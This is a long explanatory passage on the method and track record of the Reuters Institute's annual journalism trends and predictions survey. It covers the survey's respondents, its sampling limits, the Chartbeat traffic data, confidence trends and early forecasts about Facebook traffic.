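# Method and track record of the Reuters Institute's annual journalism predictions survey

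## What is the Reuters Institute's predictions survey?

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, runs an online survey in the last weeks of each year, asking senior people at news organisations what they expect and plan for the year ahead. It publishes the results each January in a report of 40 to 50 pages, under some version of the title *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions*. The 2026 edition became known well outside the news industry because respondents expected traffic from search engines to fall 43% in three years.

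Nic Newman has written or co-written every edition. Newman helped found the BBC News website, was its world editor from 1997 to 2001, and then ran digital product teams at the BBC until 2010. Newman is now a senior research associate at the Institute and, according to the notes to the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* episode on the 2026 edition, also consults for news companies on product, audience and business strategy. Executives at the same kind of company fill in the survey. This overlap probably helps with access, and it also makes the report closer to an industry insider's briefing than an independent academic study.

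### Eleven editions, not ten

Newman published yearly predictions before the Institute became involved. In *Journalism, Media and Technology Predictions 2016*, Newman (2016) mentions a ten-year run of such papers and describes the 2016 paper as the first from the Institute. The Reuters Institute (2016) announced it as the launch of a new research series, the Digital News Project.

In the 2026 edition, Newman counts it as the tenth that the Institute has published, which would put the first in 2017. But there was a 2016 report, so the 2026 edition is the eleventh. Earlier counts fit a start in 2016. Newman (2018), in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2018*, calls that edition the third, and Newman (2019) calls the next the fourth. A trade-press summary, The Fix's *16 trends and predictions for media and journalism in 2021* (2021), gives the sixth, and the Reuters Institute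 (2022) gives the seventh. The count went wrong in 2023 or 2024. Newman (2024), in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2024*, calls the ninth edition the eighth, and later editions repeat the error.

The count of Newman's own years as a forecaster is even less consistent. It rose by only five, from ten to 15, in the nine years between the 2016 and 2025 editions. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings, but a track record is best counted from 2016.

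| Edition | Place in the series | Respondents | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1st | 130 | over 25 |
| 2017 | 2nd | – | – |
| 2018 | 3rd | 194 | 29 |
| 2019 | 4th | 200 | 29 |
| 2020 | 5th | 233 | 32 |
| 2021 | 6th | 234 | 43 |
| 2022 | 7th | 246 | 52 |
| 2023 | 8th | 303 | 53 |
| 2024 | 9th | 314 | 56 |
| 2025 | 10th | 326 | 51 |
| 2026 | 11th | 280 | 51 |

Most of these counts come from the editions themselves. Those for 2020, 2021 and 2023 come from a Reuters Institute summary of findings, its *Our podcast* episode on the 2021 edition, and a University of Oxford news item. The number of respondents grew to two and a half times its original size by 2025, then fell by 46, about a seventh, in the 2026 edition. The respondents are a strategic sample, which means the Institute invites them for their senior positions rather than choosing them at random.

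Some participants skip questions, so a question can have fewer respondents than the headline count. Of the 314 people who took part for the 2024 edition, 302 answered the question about social media traffic and 299 answered the one about which platforms they would work on. The reports usually print the number who answered a question, called its base, beneath the chart.

### The Institute's other annual survey

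The predictions report is easy to confuse with the Institute's better-known Digital News Report, which comes out in June and has had the same lead author since 2012. The Digital News Report is based on a poll of the public. The European Journalism Observatory (2019) describes the 2019 edition as a YouGov survey of more than 75,000 online news consumers in 38 countries. By 2024 the project covered 47 markets and had 19 funders, according to Nielsen's *2024 Digital News Report out* (2024).

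*Trends and Predictions* (Borchardt, 2019), a slide deck by one of the Institute's directors, gives figures for both surveys. The Digital News Report had 74,000 respondents in 37 markets, and the predictions survey had 200 participants from 29 countries. A headline beginning "Reuters Institute finds" could be based on either. Claims about what readers do should come from the Digital News Report, because the predictions survey covers only what people who run news organisations think and intend.

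### Three kinds of content

Each predictions report mixes survey answers, traffic data from an outside company, and Newman's own predictions, often in the same chapter and on the same theme.

The chapter on platforms in Newman's 2024 edition is typical. It opens with data from Chartbeat, which sells audience-measurement software to publishers. During 2023, visits to news sites from Facebook fell 48%, and visits from X (formerly Twitter) fell 27%. Newman then reports that 63% of survey respondents were worried about a decline in visits from social media, and 77% planned to work harder on their own websites, apps, newsletters and podcasts. The chapter ends with a passage headed "What might happen this year?", where Newman makes predictions, only some of which draw on the survey. Other chapters and editions have the same kind of passage under slightly different headings ("What will happen this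 year?", "What may happen in 2025?").

The difference between the survey's results and the author's predictions matters most when both cover the same subject. In the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2023* (2023), 51% of respondents thought the loss or weakening of Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, would be bad for journalism. Newman, the report's author, predicted that Musk would probably step down as chief executive "sooner rather than later". The respondents' answers about Twitter's value are not evidence for or against that prediction. Musk did step down, and this counts as a correct prediction by Newman, not by the 303 executives surveyed.

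Besides these three elements, the reports include quotations from respondents, many of them unnamed, and material from background interviews. The 2020 edition added five essays. In every year's acknowledgements, Newman warns of "a significant element of speculation, particularly around specifics". In the 2016 and 2018 editions, Newman also offered to be "held accountable at the same time next year". By 2024 that offer had been dropped, though Newman still took responsibility for any mistakes.

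### Worry, confidence and effort

Most of the survey questions fall into a few types that recur from year to year, and very few ask for a forecast in the ordinary sense. Respondents rate how confident they are about journalism's prospects or their own company's, and how worried they are about some development. They also pick which sources of revenue will be important and which platforms will get more or less of their staff's effort.

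For the questions about effort, Newman publishes a net score, which is the share of respondents planning to put more effort into a platform minus the share planning to put in less. In the 2024 edition, WhatsApp had a net score of +61 and Facebook had −38. The score is good for ranking platforms, but it doesn't show how divided respondents are. A score of +40 could mean that 40% plan more effort and nobody plans less, or that 65% plan more and 25% plan less. The score also measures only what publishers intend to do, so it can be accurate even if a publisher's extra effort on TikTok, for example, achieves nothing.

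Worry is even harder to check against what happened. In *Journalism and Technology Trends and Predictions 2025*, Newman and Federica Cherubini, the Institute's director of leadership development, report that 74% of respondents were somewhat or extremely worried about possible declines in traffic from search engines that year (Newman and Cherubini, 2025). An executive could reasonably be very worried about a collapse they thought had a one-in-five chance, and the worry would not have been a mistake if search traffic then held up. The 74% figure doesn't include how large a decline respondents expected or how likely they thought it was, so it can't be tested against the outcome.

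A few questions come nearer to prediction:

- In the 2023 edition 68% expected at least some growth in income from subscriptions and other paid content. That has a direction and a deadline, though no size.
- In the 2024 edition 35% thought most of the money from licensing content to AI companies would go to big publishers, and 48% thought there would be very little for any publisher. Neither answer had a threshold attached.
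- In the 2025 edition 20% thought conversational AI interfaces would be the "next big thing", while 51% expected a slower burn.

The 43% figure in the 2026 edition is one of the few survey results in the series that later traffic data could clearly contradict, because it has both a quantity and a date.

### Google as funder

Google has supported the report from the start. The 2016 edition credits "Google and the Digital News Initiative", the company's European programme of grants and partnerships with publishers. Later editions credit its successor, the Google News Initiative.

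Google funds the report and has in the past funded some of its respondents, and many of the recent questions concern its search engine. In the 2018 edition, respondents rated technology companies from 1 to 5, and Google averaged 3.44 against 2.57 for Facebook. Newman attributed Google's higher score partly to its innovation fund and outreach programme, from which many of the European publishers in the survey had benefited.

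### Referrals, search, Discover and AI Overviews

Referral traffic is the visits or page views that reach a news site through a link on another service, such as a search engine or a social network. Visits from readers who type in the site's address or open its app don't count as referrals. Publishers care about referrals because they bring in people who would not otherwise have come, and the site can then show them advertising or offer them a subscription. Publishers also have little control over this traffic.

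Search traffic is the part of a site's traffic that comes from people clicking links in a search engine's ordinary results.

Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone app and in Chrome on phones, also sends readers to news sites. Google's software chooses the articles based on each person's interests, without the person searching for anything. Newman and Cherubini found that in 2024 Discover sent more traffic than ordinary search to the sites in Chartbeat's data, and that Discover traffic had grown 12% in a year. They also called it volatile. A publisher can lose Discover traffic without any change in how many people search for news, so a forecast about "Google traffic" is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies search or Discover.

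AI Overviews are Google's AI-written answers, which appear above its ordinary search results. The 2024 edition uses the feature's trial name, Search Generative Experience. Publishers fear that people who read the answer will see no reason to click on a link. According to the 2025 edition, Google says that links inside the answers get more clicks than links in a traditional listing, although fewer links may be visible.

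### What the Chartbeat panel can measure

The recent editions use data from Chartbeat to track referrals. The company adds up the page views that arrive from each outside source across the news sites that use its software, and the reports chart the monthly totals. The data record real behaviour on a large scale, which makes them much better evidence of past traffic than executives' recollections would be, but they have several weaknesses as a measure.

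The panel covers only Chartbeat's clients, which are not a random sample of the world's news sites. It is skewed towards North America and Europe, which each had 30% of the sites in the 2025 edition, with the other 40% spread across the rest of the world. The panel's companies and the survey respondents' companies are also separate groups, though they may overlap.

Because the charts show totals, large sites affect them more than small ones, and a flat line can hide heavy losses at particular companies. Newman and Cherubini reported no fall in aggregate search traffic for 2024, but noted that some publishers, including the owner of *The Sun*, blamed changes at Google for their own losses. The charts also count page views, so one reader who arrives ten times counts the same as ten readers who arrive once.

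The membership changes between editions. The panel had 1,930 sites in the 2024 edition, 1,899 in 2025 and 2,576 in 2026, so the last jump enlarged it by more than a third. Even within the 2025 edition the labels on the charts vary between "almost 2,000" and "over 2,000". Percentages from different years therefore cannot simply be chained together. Facebook is a case in point. The 2025 edition has referrals from Facebook down 67% over two years, while the 2026 edition, with its larger panel and a starting point in May 2023, has them down only 43%. The later start must account for some of the gap, since Facebook traffic was already falling by then. The new sites may account for some of it as well, or a partial recovery. (This 43% has nothing to do with the forecast for search, though the coincidence invites mistakes.)

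How each edition treats Discover matters most when interpreting its search figures. The 2024 edition plots a single line for Google that combines search and Discover, labelled "bumpy but stable". The 2025 edition plots the total and each part separately. If search and Discover each brought in 100 million page views, and search then fell 12% while Discover rose 12%, the total would stay at 200 million. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that search itself was stable.

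Counting rules caused a similar problem in the 2018 edition, before the reports used Chartbeat data. That edition used data from another analytics company, Parse.ly, which showed visits from Google rising steeply during 2017 as visits from Facebook fell. According to a note beside the chart, much of Google's rise came from Parse.ly's decision that summer to start counting Accelerated Mobile Pages, a fast-loading page format that Google had promoted to publishers.

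## Who is asked, and how are they chosen?

The Reuters Institute kept the online questionnaire for the 2026 edition open from 18 November to 20 December 2025. In the method note at the end of *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), Newman calls it a "closed survey", which normally means that only invited people can take part.

To qualify, a person must hold a senior editorial, commercial or product post (product staff run the website and apps) at a traditional publisher or one that started online ("digital-born"). They must also be responsible for "aspects of digital or wider media strategy".

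These conditions have barely changed in ten years. In the 2016 edition, Newman listed "technical" posts where later notes list "product" posts, and he mentioned only digital strategy. By 2020 the note also included the words "or wider media". The conditions are also loose, since almost every senior manager at a news company now has some part in digital strategy. They exclude reporters and junior staff but let the Institute choose from a very large number of executives.

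Most questions offer fixed answers, and some invite comments. More than 90% of the 2026 respondents answered most of the questions, and a majority wrote comments. Newman also thanks 17 experts and executives by name for background conversations, including people at the *Guardian*, the BBC and the Nordic publisher Schibsted. The note doesn't make clear whether any of them also filled in the questionnaire.

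The 2026 survey was open for 33 days, compared with 31 for the 2025 survey and 24 for the 2024 survey. A shorter window therefore can't explain why fewer people took part than in the 2025 survey.

### Jobs

The 280 respondents included 64 editors-in-chief, 64 chief executives or managing directors, and 51 heads of digital or innovation. Together, these groups made up 64% of respondents.

In the 2025 edition, Newman and Cherubini counted almost the same numbers of people in these jobs (65, 63 and 53). The number of other respondents fell from 145 to 101 in the 2026 edition, which accounts for 44 of the 46 respondents the survey lost. Either the Institute invited fewer people below the top rank or fewer of them replied. As a result, the 2026 respondents were more senior on average. Editors-in-chief and chief executives made up 46% of them, up from 39% a year earlier, though the figure had been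 45% in both the 2022 and 2024 editions.

According to the chart of job titles in the 2025 edition, "everyone else" includes 46 deputy or other senior editors, 21 managing editors, 19 heads of technology or product, 12 heads of audience engagement and only five heads of marketing or business development. So the commercial side consists mostly of chief executives and publishers, with few people who sell advertising or subscriptions.

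The small number of audience specialists matters more for questions about traffic. Heads of audience usually work with referral figures every day, while an editor-in-chief or chief executive is more likely to see a summary. Many respondents who forecast search traffic are probably relying on what their staff have told them. They can ask before answering, so this isn't a serious flaw, but it is a reason not to treat all 280 respondents as search specialists.

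### Types of company

About half of the respondents always come from companies that began in print. The rest of the mix has changed more, as the percentages in the method notes and their charts show:

| Edition | Print background | Broadcasters | Digital-born | Agencies and others | UK | Germany | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49 | 32 | 12 | 7 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 55 | 29 | 12 | 4 | 33 | 12 | 7 |
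| 2020 | 54 | 26 | 14 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 50 | 21 | 23 | 7 | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| 2024 | 52 | 22 | 19 | 7 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| 2025 | 54 | 25 | 18 | 6 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| 2026 | 52 | 19 | 22 | 7 | 16 | 11 | 4 |

The method notes in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions describe the proportions of each type of company as similar to previous surveys. That's fair for any two neighbouring years, but the changes have added up. The 2018 survey had about 62 respondents from broadcasters and about 23 from digital-born companies (Reuters Institute, 2018). By 2026, it had about 53 from broadcasters and about 62 from digital-born companies.

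Executives at different types of company give different answers. In the 2026 edition, the fifth of respondents who expected no income from deals with AI companies came mostly from local publishers, public broadcasters and smaller countries. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2020* (2020) mentions a notable lack of confidence among public broadcasters. A change in the mix of respondents can therefore move an average even if nobody changes their mind, but the effect is probably small. If two types of company differed by 20 percentage points on a question, and one replaced the other in a tenth of the sample, the overall result would shift by only two points.

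The table's 2025 percentages add up to 103, more than rounding four figures can produce, so either some respondents are in two categories or one of the figures is wrong. The 2026 row has the same four numbers as the 2024 row, with those for broadcasters and digital-born companies swapped. This could easily be a coincidence, but it could also be a slip in updating the old note, in which case the mix changed even less between 2025 and 2026 than the table suggests.

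The categories describe a company's origins, so "print background" covers both a national paper with a million digital subscribers and a local weekly that still depends on its print edition. The survey appears to lean towards more successful publishers. In the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2022* (2022), Newman noted that many publishers outside the survey still depended on declining income from print and broadcasting. Three years later, Newman and Cherubini wrote that many of their respondents represented richer, subscription-based publishers in Northern Europe or the United States.

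### Countries

About 16% of the 2026 respondents were from the UK, the largest share, followed by 11% from Germany. About 4% were from the United States.

The largest change since 2019 is the smaller share of British respondents. *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2019* (Newman, 2019) includes a chart of countries in which a third of the 200 respondents, or about 66 people, were from the UK. By 2022 the share had fallen to 22%, according to the Reuters Institute's chart for that edition, and it has since stayed between 16% and 19%. The 2026 edition had about 45 British respondents. Germany came second every time, and its share jumped to 15% in the 2024 edition before falling back.

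The American share has been 4% in each of the last four editions in the table, or between ten and 13 people a year. According to a standard sentence in the method notes, most respondents come from "the UK, US, or European countries". This is accurate, but it gives the United States more prominence than about 11 people out of 280 justify. In the same edition's Chartbeat panel, 797 of the sites, or 31%, are American, so the traffic data reflect the American market far more than the survey answers do.

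Most respondents still come from Europe. The 2018 and 2019 notes put the European share at 80%. Later notes give no total, but the European countries named in the 2025 chart add up to about 68%, and some of the countries with too few respondents to appear on the chart are also European.

The number of countries in the survey makes the sample look more evenly spread than it is. In the 2025 edition, 34 of the countries and territories together supplied 16% of the respondents, which is about 52 people, or one or two per country. Including so many countries lets Newman hear from editors in places such as Paraguay and Vietnam, whose comments make the report more interesting. But the samples are too small to compare most of those countries, and the averages largely reflect the views of European executives.

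### Gaps in the method notes

The notes don't include the number of people invited, so nobody can calculate the response rate, meaning the share of invited people who took part. The phrase "response rates vary" in the notes refers to skipped questions. The 280 completed surveys could have come from 350 invitations or from 3,000, and if it was 3,000, it would matter a lot who chose to reply. Executives who are anxious about AI might be keener to answer a survey about the future, or those in the most trouble might have no time for it, so the direction of any bias is also unclear.

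The notes also don't explain where the names come from. The Institute could draw on its own contacts, past respondents, Newman's industry contacts, or a more systematic directory of publishers. The number of respondents with Google grants, which Newman mentioned again in the 2020 edition, doesn't help much in identifying the source. Google funded so many European publishers that almost any list of them would probably include many recipients.

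Another gap is weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the respondents as a group match a known population. The Institute is quite open about this in the Digital News Report. Its *Methodology* for the 2026 poll describes quotas for age, gender and region in every market, for education in all but five, and for past vote in 13. The polling company YouGov then weighted the data to match census or accepted industry figures.

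The predictions survey includes no description of weighting, most likely because the responses aren't weighted. Nobody has a census of senior news executives, so there are no obvious targets to weight them to. If so, an answer from the head of a national broadcaster counts as much as one from the founder of a ten-person start-up.

It is also unclear whether one company can answer more than once. The conditions for an invitation apply to people, so an editor-in-chief, a chief executive and a head of digital at the same publisher would all qualify. The notes give the number of respondents and countries, but not the number of companies. Newman still often calls respondents "publishers", as in "Publishers expect traffic from search engines to decline by more than 40%". If several large groups each sent in three or four responses, each would have three or four times the influence of a company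 with one respondent.

The reports also don't give the number of people who take part year after year, though some probably do. Newman quotes Phil Chetwynd, global news director of the news agency AFP, in the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Styli Charalambous, chief executive of South Africa's *Daily Maverick*, in the 2022 and 2024 editions. These quotations may come from the background conversations rather than the survey, and two names are too few for an estimate.

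The overlap in respondents between years affects every comparison between editions. In the 2022 edition, 60% of respondents were confident about journalism's prospects, against 38% in 2026. If most of the same people answered both times, many of them must have become less confident. If the two groups were largely different, some of the fall could come from the change in respondents. Such a change could explain all of a four- or five-point shift, but a 22-point drop is too large for that.

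*3 questions for ... Nic Newman*, the Bonn Institute's interview about the 2026 edition, covers the reasons for executives' pessimism and what publishers should do next, but not how the Reuters Institute finds its respondents.

The Institute may have good reasons to keep the list of respondents private, since some executives speak more freely when they aren't named. It could still publish the numbers of invitations, companies and returning respondents in its method note without identifying anyone.

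### How the disclaimer came and went

In the 2026 method note, Newman warns that the results reflect a "strategic group of select industry leaders, not a representative sample". Researchers select or adjust a representative sample so that its answers can stand for a defined population, such as all news publishers in Europe.

The first editions had no such warning. The notes for 2016, 2018 and 2019 used the word "selected" for how participants were chosen, based on their senior positions, and didn't include the term "strategic sample". The 2020 note included both the term and the warning. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations used the same sentence in its summary of the next edition, *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2021* (2021), and the 2022 edition included it with "invited" in place of "selected".

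The notes for the 2024 and 2025 editions still describe a "strategic sample of select industry leaders" but no longer include the warning. It returned in 2026, with "group" in place of "sample". Because the caveat is an old one, its return doesn't show that the Institute had just discovered a problem with its survey.

The words missing from the 2024 and 2025 notes were most likely lost in editing, so their absence also doesn't show that those samples were more representative. The conditions for an invitation were the same in all these years, and Newman seems to update each note from the previous year's text. For example, the 2026 note describes questions about publishers' "digital intent in 2025", though the survey was about plans for 2026. The 2019 note is a year behind in the same way.

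The warning is in the method note at the end of the report, where few readers will reach it. The executive summary has only the unexplained phrase "strategic sample of 280 digital leaders". Search Engine Journal's *Survey*, a news story by Matt G. Southern for search marketers, helpfully puts the caveat near the top. Southern calls the respondents "a strategic group of senior leaders" and adds that they aren't a representative sample of the whole industry.

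This paraphrases the Institute's own note, including the unusual phrase "strategic group", so people who cite it as outside criticism of the survey are indirectly citing Newman.

Later in the same story, Southern again goes further than the caveat allows. Southern writes that the expected fall of more than 40% "has become a planning number" and affects budgets and headcount, but the story offers no evidence that any publisher uses it that way. Southern also writes that "280 senior media leaders" say they are scaling back service journalism (practical advice and information for readers). The survey result was a net score of −42, which means that a clear majority of those planning a change, but not all 280 leaders, plan to scale it back.

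## What can a sample of invited leaders show?

The Reuters Institute's strategic sample is what survey researchers usually call a purposive sample. The researcher decides whose answers would be most useful and invites those people. For a probability sample, researchers select people at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of being selected. Pollsters use those chances to calculate how far a sample's results are likely to differ from those for the whole population. Nobody can do this for the predictions survey, because any particular news executive's chance of being invited is unknown.

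The main weakness of purposive sampling, which statisticians found long ago, is that a sample can match the population on some characteristics and differ on others. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), produced for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes an Italian study from the 1920s that used a purposive sample matched to the whole country on seven characteristics. The statistician Jerzy Neyman pointed out in an influential 1934 paper that the sample often differed widely from the country on other characteristics. Similarly, the Reuters Institute could get the mix of countries and company types exactly right, and its respondents could still be richer or more worried about AI than the executives it never contacted.

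Baker and colleagues also distinguish three sources of bias. Most of the population may have no chance of taking part (exclusion bias), volunteers may differ from people who don't volunteer (selection bias), and many of those invited may not reply (non-participation bias). Exclusion and non-participation matter most in a closed survey like the Institute's, because editors the Institute doesn't know aren't invited and busy editors may ignore the invitation.

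### Why a margin of error wouldn't help

The survey invites its respondents rather than selecting them at random, and according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), the margin of error doesn't apply to such non-probability polls. The textbook formula would give a margin of about six percentage points for the 280 respondents to the 2026 edition (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 280)), but it measures only how much a result would vary between random samples.

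AAPOR's rules are a little looser. Since 2015 they have let researchers report a measure of precision for a non-probability sample if the researchers explain the statistical model behind it. AAPOR (2016) warns that such measures generally assume the estimates are roughly unbiased, and that assumption is in doubt for the predictions survey. Researchers may also decline to give a figure. The Reuters Institute's method notes for the 2020 and 2022 editions include no margin of error, which seems the right choice.

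More respondents wouldn't solve the problem either. Baker and colleagues explain that bias doesn't shrink as a sample grows. The American magazine *Literary Digest* had picked the winner of every presidential election since 1920, but in 1936 it sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner. The predictions survey grew from 246 respondents in the 2022 edition to 326 in the 2025 edition, which probably made its averages steadier but not necessarily closer to the views of the industry.

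Even for random samples, the published margin of error is usually too small because it leaves out errors from refusals, missing groups and badly worded questions. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, cites an AAPOR review which found that 55% of American polls from the 2020 election had an error larger than their stated margin. One group of researchers who studied more than 4,000 state-level polls proposed doubling the published margin.

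### The case for inviting people

A random sample needs a list to draw from, and no list of the world's senior news executives exists. Slides for an AAPOR (2023) webinar include the lack of a list to sample from among the features of non-probability sampling. The Institute could perhaps compile a list for one country, but covering 50 countries would be a lot of work for an annual report, and many of the executives would ignore a questionnaire from strangers.

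Refusals would then undo much of the benefit. The same slides show that response rates for the Pew Research Center's typical telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, and they describe many surveys with rates that low as basically non-probability samples. A random sample of executives with a 9% response rate would be better designed in theory, but its results might be no more trustworthy than those from an invited sample.

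A random sample might also be less useful. Most news companies are presumably small, so it would include few of the large publishers whose choices affect the rest of the industry. The people who set strategy also know things that outsiders don't, such as next year's budget and how much of their traffic came from Google last month. Asking them is sensible if the aim is to find out what they are planning. Baker and colleagues quote the statistician Leslie Kish, who called probability sampling "not a dogma, but a strategy".

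The task force, however, wants researchers who use non-probability samples to explain their methods more fully than other researchers do, because readers can't rely on the theory of random selection. The Institute's method notes, which leave out the number of invitations, don't meet that standard.

### What respondents plan to do

The survey is most useful as a record of what its respondents intend. In the 2025 edition, Newman and Cherubini report that 42% of respondents planned to launch or try out a product for young people that year, and 56% would be looking into AI chatbots and search interfaces. These figures need no statistical inference when they are used to describe only the people who answered. The remaining doubt is whether the plans succeed, and Newman and Cherubini expected that some of the AI experiments would never become finished products.

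Respondents' judgements of their own companies deserve more suspicion. In the 2022 edition, 65% rated their own organisation's coverage of climate change as good, but only 34% said the same of coverage in general, according to the Reuters Institute. Either the respondents came from unusually good newsrooms or they overrated their own, and there is no way to tell which from the survey. In the 2020 edition, 76% believed their organisation was doing a good job on gender diversity. The Institute also reported that women were much more sceptical than men about the rate of progress, so the overall figure depended on the mix of men and women who responded.

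### Confidence in journalism since 2020

The Institute has repeatedly asked how confident respondents are about journalism's prospects in the year ahead, with a separate question about their own company's. These are the percentages who said they were confident:

| Edition | Journalism | Own company |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 46 | 73 |
| 2022 | 60 | 75 |
| 2023 | – | 44 |
| 2024 | 47 | – |
| 2025 | 41 | 56 |
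| 2026 | 38 | 53 |

Take the fall in confidence in journalism from 60% in the 2022 edition (base 246) to 38% in the 2026 edition (base 280). Suppose both groups had been random samples. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that luck alone would produce between two such samples, would be:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 246 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 280) ≈ 0.043

That is about 4.3 percentage points. The drop is five times as large, so chance alone doesn't explain it. The usual 95% margin on the difference would be a little over eight points. Doubling it, as researchers cited by Kennedy proposed for election polls, gives about 17 points, which is still less than the drop.

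A change in who answered is harder to rule out, because the formula doesn't cover it, but the recorded changes look too small to explain the change in the total. In the 2020 edition, public broadcasters' average confidence in their own company was 27 points below that of the whole sample. The share of broadcasters fell by only two points between the 2022 and 2026 editions, so even if the gap in confidence in journalism were as wide, the fall would have raised the total by less than one point.

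Changes that the Institute doesn't record could matter more. If half of the 2026 respondents had also answered four years earlier, and 60% of them were still confident, only 16% of the other half could be confident, since the total was 38%. The published figures don't rule this out, but the newcomers would have to be unusually pessimistic. A real loss of confidence is the more likely explanation for most of the drop.

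The fall from 41% in the 2025 edition to 38% in the 2026 edition is not, by itself, evidence that executives became less confident during 2025. With random samples of about 326 and 280 people, the standard error of the difference would be 4.0 points, and the two results would differ by three points or more nearly half the time even if confidence hadn't changed.

MediaPost's *The Plight Of Publishers* (2026) confuses the two comparisons. It reports that confidence fell to 38% "from 60% in 2025", but that decline took four years. It's just as easy to mix up the two questions. The 44% in the 2023 edition, which Poynter (2023) correctly reported as confidence in the respondent's own company, would look like a sudden drop if someone listed it with the figures for confidence in journalism.

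The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. Newman and Cherubini compared their 41% with the 60% in the 2022 edition and called the decline "alarming". Compared with the 46% in the 2020 edition, the fall was five points. Even the 2026 figure is only eight points below the 2020 one, a difference of 1.8 standard errors, which is just within the range that pollsters usually attribute to chance. The 2022 edition followed a year in which digital advertising grew by 30%, its fastest rate ever, so much of the later fall may be a return from an unusual high.

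The fall in confidence was also matched mostly by a rise in neutral answers, at least at first. Between the 2022 and 2025 editions, the confident share fell by 19 points, while the neutral share rose from 30% to 42% and the share who said they weren't confident rose from 10% to 17%.

The survey can pick up large swings in mood, such as the fall in the share of executives confident in their own companies from 75% in the 2022 edition to 44% in the 2023 edition. Shifts of less than about eight points between editions mean little, even before allowing for changes in who took part.

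### From the respondents to the industry

Generalising to all news publishers is much riskier. The 2022 edition includes a rough check. Industry data showed that people in some countries, including the UK and the United States, read significantly less online news during 2021, yet 44% of respondents said their own traffic had gone up. Geography may partly explain the difference, since only about a quarter of respondents were from those two countries. The rest may reflect the survey's apparent lean towards more successful publishers, which would also fit with 59% of respondents reporting higher revenue and only 8% saying things had got worse.

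Statistical adjustment can reduce this kind of error but rarely removes it. Baker and colleagues discuss at least eight studies that compared adjusted web survey results with more reliable figures, and the adjustments generally corrected only part of the error. The researchers in those studies had population data to adjust to, which the Institute lacks.

Large majorities are safer to generalise from than close results. In the 2025 edition, 87% of respondents said generative AI was fully or somewhat transforming newsrooms. The true figure for the industry could be 30 points lower and still be a majority. But in the same edition, 31% wanted to cut ties with technology platforms and 31% wanted to strengthen them. A small bias in the sample could hide a lead for either view, so this result is almost no evidence of which is more common among publishers at large.

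### Lawsuits, licensing and Google's money

Many respondents have a financial interest in the answers. A publisher that is suing or negotiating with an AI company has a reason to stress the harm it expects. In the 2024 edition, Newman expected publishers to press AI companies for compensation for lost traffic and revenue, and described the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI as probably the first of many. A year later, 36% of commercial publishers in the survey expected significant income from licensing deals with technology and AI companies, double the earlier share.

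No source shows that respondents exaggerate for this reason, and each would gain little by doing so, because one executive among about 300 can barely move an average. There is also some evidence that executives don't use the survey to lobby. In the 2020 edition, when publishers were already complaining about unfair competition from platforms, only 18% expected intervention by policymakers to help journalism, 25% expected it to hurt, and 56% thought it would make no difference. People trying to build support for regulation would be unlikely to answer this way. But that edition came before the current disputes over AI, and by the 2022 edition 41% thought intervention might help.

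Google's funding could have the opposite effect, by making respondents or the Institute more reluctant to criticise the company. Newman linked Google's relatively good ratings to its grants, which is some evidence of an effect on respondents. In the 2020 edition, Google was the only platform that more than half of respondents rated average or better for supporting journalism. They were less favourable about its handling of misinformation. Only 34% rated its search engine's efforts average or better, compared with 41% for Twitter's.

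The 2025 edition refers to "rapacious AI-driven platforms" in its executive summary and has a chapter on search with "Existential Challenge" in its title. This wording doesn't seem meant to protect a sponsor. Funding could still influence which questions the Institute asks, but no source shows that it has.

### Executives as forecasters

How well the sample represents the industry matters less for a forecast. A survey of every news executive in the world could still be wrong about what Google will do, and a survey of a small, unrepresentative group could be right. The usual argument for averaging many people's forecasts is that their errors cancel out. Baker and colleagues call this the "wisdom of crowds" and note that it should work best when the group is diverse and its members judge independently. News executives read the same trade press and deal with the same few platforms, so many of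 their errors are probably in the same direction.

In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey studied ten years of a Duke University survey in which chief financial officers forecast the return on the American stock market. The executives also gave a low and a high figure that were meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, they did so only 36% of the time. Executives who were too sure about the market tended to be too sure about their own companies as well. The comparison with news executives is limited, because stock returns are notoriously hard to predict and finance chiefs have no special knowledge of them, whereas an editor or publisher can see how many readers arrive from Google each month. Since the Duke result concerns the width of the executives' ranges, it is a reason to allow for a wider range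 of outcomes than news executives themselves would, but not to think that their forecasts of lost traffic are too high or too low.

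## Did earlier editions foresee the fall in traffic from Facebook and Twitter?

The fall in traffic from Facebook and Twitter is the best test so far of whether senior news executives can foresee a loss of readers. Newman and Cherubini reported in the 2025 edition that sites in the Chartbeat panel lost 67% of their traffic from Facebook and 50% from Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) over the two years from January 2023.

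The survey's respondents mostly didn't forecast the fall in traffic from Facebook and Twitter. In the 2023 edition, which came out just as the measured fall began, they planned to put less effort into both platforms, but the edition has no estimate of how much traffic they expected to lose. The Institute asked about falling social traffic a year later, when about half of the Facebook traffic had already gone. The 2018 edition is better evidence of foresight. In it, Newman reported that many publishers feared Facebook would show users less news that year, and Facebook announced such a change within days.

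### 2016 and 2017: Facebook as a rival publisher

The 2016 edition saw a danger that Facebook would want too much news. In 2015, Facebook had launched Instant Articles, which opened publishers' stories inside the Facebook app. It promised publishers a wider audience and up to 100% of the advertising revenue. But someone who reads a story this way never visits the publisher's site, so the publisher gets no referral traffic.

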